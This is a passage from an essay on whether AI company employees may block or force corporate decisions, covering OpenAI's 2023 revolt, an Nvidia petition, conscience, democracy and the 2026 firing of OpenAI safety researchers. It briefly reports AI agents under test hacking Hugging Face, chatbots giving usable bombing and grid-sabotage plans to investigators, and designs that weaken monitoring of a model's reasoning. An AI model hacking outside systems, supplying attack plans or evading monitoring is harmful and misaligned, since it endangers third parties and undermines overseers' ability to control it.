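Catanzaro's experience may explain why. People on X replied that Huang should fire him when he came back, and one accused him of conspiring to remove Huang, according to Bal's *Jensen should fire you when he's back*. These were strangers, and no report suggests that Huang has punished anyone. But Huang was running the company again less than two weeks later, and a more junior employee who had read the replies would have had good reason to keep quiet.

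Few people would have signed the Nvidia letter just to please a returning boss, since his return looked unlikely. On 14 November a prediction market put the chance at about 9%. The directors he had left behind were still in charge, so signing was, if anything, a risk. At OpenAI the incentives changed within a day, once most of the company had signed and Microsoft had offered everyone a job. Employees could then expect to work for Altman again whether or not the board gave in.

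The first-hand testimony from OpenAI, by Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, suggests that fear for the company mattered more than fear of colleagues. They are unusual witnesses because both had supplied complaints about Altman and so had more to fear from his return than an ordinary engineer did.

Most explanations that involve peer pressure come from outsiders. In *why did openai employees sign*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant was reminded of communist elections in which the party got 99% of the vote. He argued that anyone who refused to sign would join a short public list of people who disliked the boss. Another suspected that managers, who tended to own the most stock, had told their subordinates to sign. Others thought that the staff simply liked Altman, or were excited about the technology and did not want to lose a successful company. None of these participants claimed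 inside knowledge, so the motives they suggested are plausible, but there is no evidence in the discussion that anyone acted on them.

The possibility of pressure weakens a public letter as evidence of what employees think, even if no pressure is proven. At OpenAI, 747 of 770 employees signed. If only 462 employees (60%) had wanted the board to go, and 285 of the 308 who had doubts had signed to avoid standing out, the letter would still have had 747 signatures (97%). In a secret ballot, those 285 could have voted as they liked, and the result would have been 60%.

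More generally, let *s* be the share of employees who sincerely support a letter and *f* the share of everyone else who sign anyway. If all the sincere supporters sign, then

*signature rate = s + (1 − s) × f*

The table shows how much sincere support a 97% signature rate implies at different levels of pressure.

| Share of the unconvinced who sign anyway | Sincere support |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
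| 50% | 94% |
| 80% | 85% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 94% | 50% |

A majority of OpenAI's staff really did support the letter, unless pressure was so extreme that about 94% of the unconvinced signed it. The 97% signing rate is therefore decent evidence that most employees wanted Altman back, though poor evidence that nearly all of them did.

Early signatures reveal more about employees' own opinions than late ones do, because the first people to sign have fewer colleagues alongside them and less idea of who will win. Holdouts also become more conspicuous as others sign. In a company of 770, someone who hasn't signed is one of 385 when half have signed, but one of 30 when 740 have. At OpenAI, the 500 or so people who signed before the letter became public are therefore better evidence of what employees thought than those who signed later that day.

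The formula leaves out people who agree with a letter but are afraid to sign it. There may have been many of them at Nvidia, because the board was still in charge and had ruled out Huang's return. The petition could therefore have understated support for Huang, whereas OpenAI's probably overstated support for Altman.

### Who gets hired, and who stays

A secret ballot would protect only the doubters who still work at the company. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 people, 300 distrust the leader. Each year 20% of the doubters leave, compared with 5% of the leader's supporters, and nine out of ten replacements are supporters. After three years only about 175 doubters remain, and the leader's support has risen from 70% to more than 82% without anyone changing their mind.

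The OpenAI staff who judged the board in 2023 were not a random sample of people who understood AI. Several researchers, including Dario Amodei, had left about three years before the revolt and founded Anthropic. Altman also told the interviewer Lex Fridman, "I still approve every single hire at OpenAI," though that does not mean he tested recruits for loyalty. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested instead that a company offering both noble principles and very high pay will mostly attract people who want the pay, because there are more of them.

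At Anthropic, belief in the mission is part of the job interview. Former employees told a syndicated columnist carried by NDTV that the "house view" on existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, was difficult to contradict when talking to colleagues. The columnist also worries about groupthink among the seven founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes and may reinforce one another's convictions.

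The evidence for this is thin. The column does not name or count the former employees, and it includes no response from Anthropic. People who have left a company may also be more critical than those who stayed. Some of the agreement is easy to explain without pressure, because people who think AI is dangerous have an obvious reason to apply to a company founded on that belief. Staff can also agree about the danger but disagree about what Anthropic should do, as Jacob Coxon's colleagues showed when they endorsed his criticisms.

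If Anthropic's staff do think alike, they might be very good at resisting a leader who abandoned the mission. But they would be much worse at noticing that the mission itself was mistaken, because nearly everyone who thought it was would have worked somewhere else. For example, they might not notice that building powerful AI to make it safe was speeding up the danger.

### Donations against the boss

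OpenAI's staff have shown since 2023 that they can disagree with the leaders they helped to reinstate. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund Leading the Future, a super PAC whose targets included Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who supported states' right to pass AI safety laws. The OpenAI employees who donated most gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, according to *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026).

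A donation is better evidence of conviction than a signature because it costs money. Federal records name anyone who gives a candidate more than $200, so the company's president could see that these employees were opposing him. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports, citing one employee, that staff also pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, about OpenAI's links to the super PAC at a tense meeting in May 2026. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said under his own name that he disliked a lot of what he had heard about the group. By then OpenAI had distanced itself from the super PAC, which made the criticism safer.

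However, the largest donors are a small and probably wealthy group, and their donations do not show what most of the staff thought. Donors who ignored their own company's president may also have been following their friends in AI safety rather than judging for themselves. Pho and Waldron point out that OpenAI's donors took the same side as Anthropic's, where workers and executives gave "in lockstep".

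Opposing an executive's politics is also easier than helping to remove him. Employees who donated to Bores could expect to keep their colleagues, projects and shares whoever won the election. They might still support Altman or Brockman if a board dismissed either of them.

### When is loyalty reasonable?

Following a leader can be a considered choice. An employee who has worked with a chief executive for ten years has seen him make hundreds of decisions, including some he regrets. A part-time director mostly sees him at board meetings, which he has had time to prepare for. OpenAI's independent directors, for example, had to rely heavily on a memo by Sutskever, parts of which had not been checked. If the employee and the director disagree about the chief executive's character, the employee may well be the better judge.

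Employees can also have good reasons that have little to do with the leader. One participant in the LessWrong discussion, who worked in finance, said that if his company had behaved like OpenAI's board he would have wondered, "If this is how they treat the CEO, how will they treat me?" Another replied that an ordinary employee is not a chief executive. That is true, but people who have watched a board dismiss someone without explanation are entitled to doubt its judgement on other matters.

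The argument from close knowledge applies to fewer people than it seems to. Huang's 60 or so direct reports made up about one in 700 of Nvidia's employees, and most of the 10,000 signers must have known him largely from speeches, emails and reputation. At OpenAI, a much smaller company, Sutskever and Murati did know Altman well, but they wanted him back for the company's sake, which is a reasonable motive but little evidence of his good character.

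Directors sometimes know a company's leader well, too. Nvidia's board consisted largely of early investors and Huang's longtime confidants, who knew him at least as well as most of his employees did, but they still accepted his resignation. Talking Points Memo's *Jensen Restoration Movement Scores Big Win* calls the board's decision to remove him more surprising than its decision to take him back.

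Staff are also better at judging some things than others. Nvidia's engineers could tell whether Huang was good at running a chip company. But even after years of working with him, they had no way of knowing whether a foreign government had targeted him or whether he had been honest with the directors about it. The engineer who wrote to the suggestion box sensibly proposed showing staff the findings before asking for their opinion. The directors instead reinstated Huang before their investigation had finished.

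## What could give employees a right to decide?

Being able to block a decision does not give anyone the right to block it. People who defend employee power usually point to what employees know, their freedom of conscience, the company's power over their working lives, or the lack of anyone else who can act in time. These reasons could support different rights, such as a right to warn others about a decision, to take no part in it, to vote on it, or to make it. A reason that justifies warning others may be far too weak to justify letting employees make the decision.

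### What employees know

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, according to TIME, and six withheld their names. The seven named signatories included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement that spring.

The signers reasoned that AI companies know much more than outsiders about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The companies have only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public, and they have a financial reason to avoid oversight. Until governments can oversee the companies effectively, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". But confidentiality agreements stop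 employees from raising concerns outside the company. Whistleblower laws don't help much because they mainly cover illegal acts, and many of the risks come from conduct that is still legal.

The signers asked AI companies for four commitments. Companies would not forbid or punish criticism about risks. They would set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would let staff raise concerns openly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The signers accepted that employees should use the anonymous route first once a good one existed.

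None of this would let employees block a launch. In Bovens's terms, the signers wanted to inform the forum that judges the companies, without claiming to be that forum themselves.

In *Employees as Regulators*, the law professor Jennifer Fan (2020) saw a larger role for employees. She argued that technology companies change faster than the law, and that employees with scarce skills can act as a check on them. In one of her examples, a Google employee started a spreadsheet in 2015 in which colleagues reported their own salaries. It indicated that women earned less than men, and that the gap persisted as they were promoted. The US Department of Labor later audited pay data for about 21,000 workers at Google's headquarters and found disparities against women across almost the whole workforce. Google said it had spent $270,000 correcting minor discrepancies, but its analysis left out 11% of employees.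 Sharing inside knowledge through the spreadsheet helped employees negotiate and drew attention to a problem, but it did not let them set anyone's pay.

*A Public Calling for Private Employees* (Van Loo, 2026) cites research finding that private employees do more to detect and prevent crime than regulators, police and auditors combined. Van Loo wants regulators to give engineers, scientists and salespeople more confidential ways to report misconduct, and society to see employees as having a duty to the public as well as to shareholders. But the employees he describes would mostly be helping to enforce existing laws. Employees who stop a lawful product are making a new rule, and being good at detecting crime doesn't qualify them to do that.

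The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, argues that a society that takes AI workers' knowledge seriously should give them a real part in their companies' decisions. AI changes constantly, so regulators learn about each development late, while the people who build it know more and learn it sooner. She calls these workers "our best experts" and says that protecting whistleblowers is not enough.

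One problem with this argument is that most employees see only their own part of the company. An engineer who keeps the training computers running may know little about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff knew less than the directors did about the matter in dispute. There may be some risks that nobody understands. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that the company "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify".

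Outsiders can also discover a lot on their own. Kornbluh describes a test in which investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, pretended to be planning attacks. Four leading chatbots gave them usable plans for a bombing and for sabotaging the electricity grid. Each plan took less than 12 hours. But those chatbots were already available to the public, and before a launch, insiders may still be the only people who can see the danger.

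A harder problem is that knowing a risk is different from deciding whether other people should bear it. Even if all of a company's engineers agree that a new model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, whether that is acceptable depends on what people would gain from the model, what they would lose in the disaster and how they feel about the gamble. Similarly, a patient decides whether to have an operation even though the surgeon knows the odds better.

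Defenders of employee power can reply that executives already make this choice for everyone, and are no better qualified. Sam Altman has said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. But nobody elected his employees either, so this reply weakens the executives' claim without strengthening the employees' claim. Employees' knowledge gives them a good claim to be heard before a decision and gives regulators a good reason to protect them, but it does not show that employees should make the decision.

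### What conscience allows

When Dario Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, he wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request", according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic CEO 'Cannot in Good Conscience Accede' to Pentagon's AI Demand*. He was speaking for a company, but appeals to conscience are more familiar from individuals. Many countries excuse conscientious objectors from fighting, on the principle that nobody should have to do what they believe is seriously wrong.

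A conscientious objector's right covers only his own actions, so it gives him no say over whether the war continues. By the same reasoning, an engineer may decline to work on a targeting system, but her conscience gives her no authority over whether the army should have one, and still less over who runs her company.

Refusing to do something also takes less justification than telling others what to do. The engineer is justified in refusing if she sincerely believes the targeting system is wrong and is willing to bear the consequences. She does not have to prove it, just as a pacifist does not have to win an argument about pacifism. But if she wants to control what her colleagues do, she owes them reasons they could accept, because they have consciences too and may have reached the opposite conclusion.

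It is less clear how closely someone's work must be connected to a wrong before conscience gives her a strong claim. Fan describes two disputes from 2018, when US immigration authorities were separating migrant parents from their children. More than 300 Microsoft employees signed a letter against the company's $19.4 million contract with the immigration enforcement agency. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that Microsoft was supporting the agency's email, calendars, messaging and documents, and had no part in the separations. At Salesforce, 650 employees objected to a contract with the border agency. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that he opposed the separations but that Salesforce's products were not directly involved. Both companies kept their contracts.

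An engineer asked to write software for separating families would have had an excellent reason to refuse. Someone who maintained email for thousands of organisations, including the immigration agency, had a weaker reason. Almost any work helps somebody do something wrong, so if even the most distant connection gave employees a right to decide, every employee could judge every customer. The person maintaining the email could still ask for different work or resign.

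### When everyone refuses

The difference between refusal and command is harder to see when nobody else can do the work. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* gives a hypothetical example in which OpenAI's leaders order researchers to switch to a "looped transformer", a design that would make a model harder to monitor. The researchers refuse because they think it is unsafe. Altman tells them that Anthropic will build one first if they don't. The researchers call friends at Anthropic and ask whether employees there would strike if their company tried to build one.

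Suppose that only 40 people can build a looped transformer, and each of them declines for their own reasons while carrying on with their other work. Nobody will get the model, just as if the 40 had the authority to ban it. But each of them has only declined to build it, and it would be odd to say that an engineer loses her right to refuse because 39 other people agree with her, since the right would then protect her conscience only when her refusal made no difference.

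Suppose that the 40 also stop their other work until both companies promise that nobody will ever build the model. They have no moral objection to this other work, but are withholding it to control people who might be willing to build a looped transformer, so this is a command. The planned strike at Anthropic would be closer to this second case, because strikers normally stop all their work.

One way to tell refusing from commanding is to ask what the employees would do if the company found willing replacements. Those who were only refusing might be dismayed and argue against the project, but they would have no further terms to impose, whereas those who were commanding would keep pressuring the company because they wanted to stop the project and not just their own part in it.

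By this test, conscience does not justify the OpenAI revolt, because the signers did not object to any of their own work. Each was free to leave for Microsoft, but together they used the prospect of leaving to choose who would sit on the board. The Google employees who wrote to Sundar Pichai in April 2026 also went beyond personal refusal by asking the whole company to reject classified work. But they made no threat, so they were only trying to persuade him, which requires no special right.

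The test is easy to cheat. Someone who wants to stop a project can describe their refusal to work on it as a matter of conscience and quietly encourage everyone else with the necessary skills to refuse too. Others cannot read the employees' motives, but they can see which work the employees withhold and whether they set terms for returning to it.

Employees whose refusal has a large effect probably owe others more than a lone objector among a thousand employees does. If every doctor in a region refuses to perform a lawful treatment, many people would expect them at least to give notice and tell patients where else to go. Similarly, the 40 researchers should say early that they will not build the model, so that the company can make other plans, and they should not sabotage anyone who tries to build it. These duties make a mass refusal less disruptive without requiring anyone to do work they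 think is wrong.

### The company as a government

Another argument for giving employees power is that their employers govern them. It applies even to employees who have no special knowledge or moral objections. In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that employers' power over workers is a form of government. Managers give orders, punish disobedience and sometimes control what people do outside work, yet workers usually have no say in the rules. Anderson rejected the standard answer that workers who dislike the rules can quit, arguing that a dictatorship does not become free just because its citizens can emigrate. According to OnLabor, the law professor Cynthia Estlund discussed the limited relevance of this right to leave in her review of the book.

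*In Defense of Workplace Democracy* (2016), by Ferreras and the political theorist Hélène Landemore, defends the comparison between firms and states, including against the objection that shareholders' property rights entitle them to rule. Ferreras now applies the comparison to AI companies. She writes that it would seem ridiculous today for property owners in the House of Lords to govern Britain without a House of Commons. She thinks a company run by its shareholders alone is no easier to defend, because employees invest their labour in it just as shareholders invest their money. She therefore proposes an elected chamber of workers with a veto.

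Anderson's argument is weaker for star AI researchers than for most workers, because they really can leave. It is stronger for the people who label data and moderate content for AI companies, who are often from poorer countries and in insecure jobs. Reis deliberately leaves them out of the term "AI workers" and describes the researchers and engineers it does cover as relatively privileged. The workers with the strongest claim to a vote therefore have the least power to demand one. Even a formal employee vote might exclude them, because many work for contractors. Estlund warns that having a voice within a workplace may matter much less as companies replace long-term employees with suppliers or robots.

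The more serious difficulty is that the argument covers decisions about employees' working lives, but not decisions that expose the public to danger. If an AI company is like a state, its employees are the citizens and everyone else lives in a neighbouring country. The citizens may have a right to elect the government that rules them, but this does not entitle them to build a dam that floods their neighbours.

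In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin examined the principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. This principle would give those neighbours a voice. But who is affected depends on the outcome, so a fair vote would have to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Goodin concluded that the principle, applied strictly, would give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything. Where that is impractical, he suggested limiting what a group can do to outsiders or making the group compensate them.

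The principle helps employees a lot when the decision concerns working hours or parental leave, because these mainly affect them. It helps them very little when the decision is whether to launch a dangerous model. Suppose votes were proportional to what people had at stake, and each of a company's 5,000 employees had a thousand times as much at stake in the launch as each of 300 million members of the public. The employees would have 5 million votes and the public 300 million, so the employees' share would be less than 2%.

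Some safety questions are also questions about working life. Astral Codex Ten mentions protection for whistleblowers, the size of safety teams, and AI that could do AI researchers' jobs. US labour law protects employees from dismissal if they strike over workplace conditions, but not if they strike over a safety issue unrelated to the workplace. A researcher can therefore reasonably ask for a say in how automation changes her job. But she and her colleagues are not entitled to decide whether the world should have self-improving AI just because it might put her out of work.

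Ferreras's best reply is that shareholders have no right to decide such things for the public either. Workers at least bring a variety of ethical concerns that society would like to see in the design of AI, and she hopes that democratic companies would cooperate better with democratic governments. If a company also needed its employees' consent, they could stop some reckless launches, but they could also stop launches that the public wanted, or allow dangerous ones because they owned shares. The public has reason to doubt that AI companies' employees represent it just because some of them share its worries. American colonists rejected Britain's similar claim that Parliament represented them even though they could not vote for it.

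### Acting when the law is slow

In December 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that AI is moving so fast that there often won't be time to wait for governments to act. He said employees should therefore object loudly when their companies behave badly, and sometimes quit and speak out in public. This argument from necessity does not require employees to represent anyone. Wiblin thinks objecting and quitting work partly because companies need talented staff and fear that those staff will decide the companies are "the bad guys".

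Wiblin's main example was a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had privately circulated. Under the bill, the federal government could stop a company from training a model only if the commerce secretary persuaded one federal court in Washington that the danger was imminent. Each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin believed the bill was also meant to take away the states' power to halt a dangerous model, although the leaked text did not do this. Anthropic has said it will rewrite parts of the bill. Wiblin asked Anthropic's employees to keep pressing the company, because he wanted more public authorities to be able to stop an AI company.

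A common worry about stopgaps is that they become permanent. Politicians may feel less urgency about AI if they expect conscientious engineers to warn of dangers. Companies could cite those engineers as a reason not to regulate, and employees could come to feel entitled to their influence. There is little direct evidence that any of this has happened so far. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter is evidence against it, because its signers asked the government for new powers instead of claiming them for themselves.

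The history of other safeguards is also somewhat reassuring. *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) compares fifty older mechanisms for controlling dangerous decisions and finds that almost all of them began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. McKee suggests that an AI laboratory could start by publishing who has the authority to stop a decision, with contracts, independent bodies and laws to follow. An informal check can thus develop into a lawful one. But a list of established mechanisms may leave out the voluntary rules that companies quietly dropped, as Google dropped its weapons pledge.

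Any train passenger may pull the brake in an emergency, but that does not let her choose the next station or keep the train standing after the crew has dealt with the danger. Similarly, employees who acted out of necessity would need to face a serious danger that no lawful body could deal with in time, and they would have to stand aside once such a body could decide. Necessity might justify refusing to launch a model over a weekend while regulators examined it, but it would not justify replacing a board of directors.

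Necessity is a much weaker argument when the government has had time to act and chosen not to. Reis argues that states often have reasons to rely on powerful AI companies instead of restraining them, because the companies add to national power. Kornbluh notes that President Trump said in China that the United States opposed "anything to control" the technology. If governments do not intend to act, a temporary power for employees has no natural end, and employees who impose a rule that an elected government has rejected are no longer acting in the absence of a government decision.

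A government's inaction may not match what voters want, however. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans supported immediate federal regulation of AI, and 63% supported a pause in AI development and data-centre construction while safeguards were put in place. These figures make it harder to say that the public has chosen to let the companies develop AI as fast as they can. But supporting a pause is different from wanting AI engineers to impose one, so the poll doesn't give employees a mandate either.

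### Overruling an elected government

The democratic objection was clearest in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that "you can't put the rules and the policies of the United States military" in private hands (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the government, not the company selling the technology, should determine which military uses are lawful (Castro, 2026, *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*). Even Amodei agreed that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

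These officials' objection to a company applies even more strongly to its employees. A board has legal duties and shareholders can vote it out, whereas managers hire employees for their technical skills and nobody outside the company helps choose them. More than 77 million people voted for the president who appointed Hegseth, while about 1,000 signed the Google letter against classified work. If those 1,000 could decide what technology the US military used, some of the best-paid people in the country would have more influence over its defence than millions of voters. Voters can also replace a government they dislike. Sharma and Monalisa's *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* contrasts governments in this respect with the private companies on which they increasingly depend.

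Employees' good intentions do not answer this objection. People in a democracy disagree about how to fight wars and how much risk to take with new technology, and they settle those disagreements by procedures that count an engineer's vote the same as a cleaner's. An engineer who gets her way because she is hard to replace has set that equality aside, even if her opinion is better.

AI employees also seem poorly placed to speak for people who oppose their industry. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that nobody voted to build AI that could replace human workers, and that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build it at all. People who would say no are unlikely to take a job building it, so a vote among employees would mostly be about how to proceed and would leave out much of the public's disagreement.

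The objection is weaker against a refusal. Castro argues that in a market economy the military decides what to buy, and companies decide what to sell and on what terms. If the government dislikes a company's terms, it can go to a competitor. The same reasoning applies to workers, since winning an election does not entitle a government to a particular engineer's labour. Castro was more troubled by the threat to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which went beyond declining to buy and punished the company for refusing.

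This defence assumes that the government can get the work done elsewhere. Toh and Mullins wrote in October 2026 that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Anthropic's models, eight months after blacklisting the company. If employees at every leading laboratory refused the same work, the government might have no alternative but to hire and train its own engineers, which could take years. The employees would still be entitled to refuse, but they could no longer say that they were leaving the decision to others.

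It also matters which part of the government made the decision. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" came from the executive branch, and Castro wanted Congress to settle the question. Amodei argued that some AI-driven surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up. Agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, a practice that members of both parties in Congress had opposed. AI could combine those records into a picture of anyone's life. Employees who resisted such a use until Congress voted would be delaying an official's decision on a question that elected lawmakers had not settled. If Congress debated the surveillance and allowed it, employees would have a much weaker case for holding out, unless the law violated people's basic rights.

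In the 2023 revolt at OpenAI, staff overrode a nonprofit's board rather than an elected government. The public had not chosen the directors and could not remove them. But unlike the staff who forced most of them out, the directors had a legal duty to a charitable purpose. The democratic objection therefore applies to the staff too, though less strongly than if they had defied a law.

Any right of employees to decide would apply equally to those who wanted to move faster. If Congress ordered a pause in AI training, a company's engineers might threaten to leave for a foreign laboratory unless their employer fought to overturn it. They might have inside knowledge, scarce skills and a sincere belief that delay would cause deaths. If this would not entitle them to overrule Congress, the same standard should apply to engineers who want to slow AI down.

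## To whom do employees answer when they use this power?

Employees who force a decision they had no clear right to make might still have to answer for it afterwards. Under Bovens's definition, they are accountable only if someone can demand an explanation from them, judge it and impose consequences. The 747 OpenAI employees who signed the November 2023 letter are the best test case, because no other AI workforce has used its power so fully.

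OpenAI was the obvious body to ask the signers for an explanation, but they had demanded that every director resign, and the new board was in place because of their revolt. That board commissioned a review, and the published findings covered Altman and the old directors but not the staff.

Nobody required the signers to say what they knew about Altman's honesty, why an independent inquiry would not have been enough, or how much money each of them expected from the pending share sale. Each signer could also truthfully say that one signature more or less would have changed nothing. When many people contribute to a result, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands.

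It is also unclear what standard anyone judging the signers would have applied. Companies have rules about confidentiality and expenses, but OpenAI had no known rule about when staff may overrule a board. Journalists and the public could form opinions of the signers but do little to them. The signers kept their jobs, and the share sale went ahead three months later.

### What the law asks of employees

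Employees do have legal duties to their employer. In general, they may not work for a competitor while employed, take business opportunities that belong to the company, or misuse its trade secrets. Contracts usually add a duty of confidentiality, though this has limits. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, that the company's agreements could penalise workers who took concerns to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected the right to go to any government agency, according to Press Herald (2024).

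None of these duties makes an ordinary employee answerable to shareholders or the public for signing a letter or resigning. A director who wrecks the company for personal gain may be sued for breach of fiduciary duty, but an engineer whose resignation lowers the share price does not face such a suit. Delaware's Supreme Court held in 2009, however, that a corporation's officers owe the same fiduciary duties as its directors, so a senior executive who joined a revolt for personal gain could in principle face a claim that a junior colleague would not.

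The company's main remedy is dismissal, and US labour law restricts it only in part. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees, with or without a union, when they act together over pay and working conditions. Courts have generally treated the choice of senior managers as the employer's business. The Act protects a protest about that choice mainly when the manager's conduct or departure directly affects the protesters' working conditions. OpenAI's staff could have argued that their jobs were at risk, but a demand to replace the whole board goes well beyond that.

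The Act also leaves out supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others. In 1974 the Supreme Court confirmed that the Act excludes managers who shape company policy too. A research director could therefore have less legal protection against being dismissed for signing a letter than a junior engineer who signed the same one, even though the director's departure might hurt the company more.

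Even employees with a good claim can wait years for an answer. In June 2022, eight SpaceX engineers helped write an open letter that called Elon Musk's behaviour on Twitter an embarrassment and asked executives to enforce the company's harassment policy. SpaceX fired four of them the next day and the other four within weeks, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks*. The company's president told staff that the letter had made employees feel "uncomfortable, intimidated and bullied".

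The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, brought a complaint in 2024 but dropped it in February 2026, after another federal agency claimed jurisdiction over SpaceX. In November 2026 an appeals court ruled 2–1 that the engineers' separate lawsuit could stay in court instead of going to private arbitration. More than four years after the dismissals, no court has tested their allegations. The appeals court's ruling rests on a 2022 law about sexual harassment and assault, which would not help engineers who criticised a chief executive for being reckless with AI.

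### Three people and 747

A company's ability to punish dissent depends heavily on how many people it would have to punish. The higher figure in the earlier example of the researchers' threat to quit was $6 million per departure. At that rate, losing three employees would cost $18 million, while losing 747 would cost about $4.5 billion, which few boards would pay to enforce discipline.

It also matters whom the protesters support, because a leader restored by a revolt has good reason to be grateful to those who joined it. Jakub Pachocki, one of the three researchers who resigned over Altman's dismissal, was OpenAI's chief scientist by 2026. He may have been promoted entirely for his research, but resigning in protest did him no lasting harm.

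In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. The Information reported that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman. Aschenbrenner says he was really fired for taking a security concern to the board. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, finds his claim credible and compares his dismissal with those that followed two years later.

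### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni specialised in monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the working that many AI models write out before they answer, which can reveal that a model is planning something harmful. Wang co-led the company's programme for developing formal arguments that its systems are safe. She had also signed "Pacing the Frontier" and, according to the researchers, coined the term "pacing".

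In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, conduct a limited investigation and assigned Korbak to the team working with METR. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Meanwhile, Balesni was promoting an agreement among AI companies not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss the agreement with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared.

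On 1 September, The Information published an article about a secret technique in OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security officers asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, the company called all three into separate meetings at the same hour and fired them, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The researchers and Greenblatt deny leaking anything to the press.

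OpenAI has described its reasons for the dismissals only in general terms. When they became public on 1 October, it said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later spoke of a pattern of misconduct. The researchers say they never received a written explanation. The table lists the reasons they say they heard, drawn from Hindustan Times and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

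| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He had permission and shared no secrets |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

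OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access in itself. Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Balesni later said part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

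On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI: its Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise of "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. They also asked it to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to hold back from developments that would weaken that ability further. Finally, they asked it to support open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders, with clear rules about what staff may do. They did not ask for their jobs back or for anyone to resign. They closed by recalling the slogan that OpenAI "is nothing without its people", which staff had used in support of Altman in 2023.

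OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly the next day. They said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but gave no details, because the company generally keeps employment matters private. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, agreed that models should remain monitorable, and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready, according to the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It is not publicly known whether any of the three oversight bodies answered.

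OpenAI gave up very little by agreeing with the letter. As Zvi observes, it would have expressed support for the recommendations whether or not it was sincere. He also accepts that a company with good grounds for a dismissal may have legal, ethical and practical reasons not to publish those grounds.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they wanted answers by 13 November, but no reply has come to light. They could not compel him to answer. When the same group sought sworn testimony from AI executives in August, The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* pointed out that only the Republican Speaker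 could arrange it.

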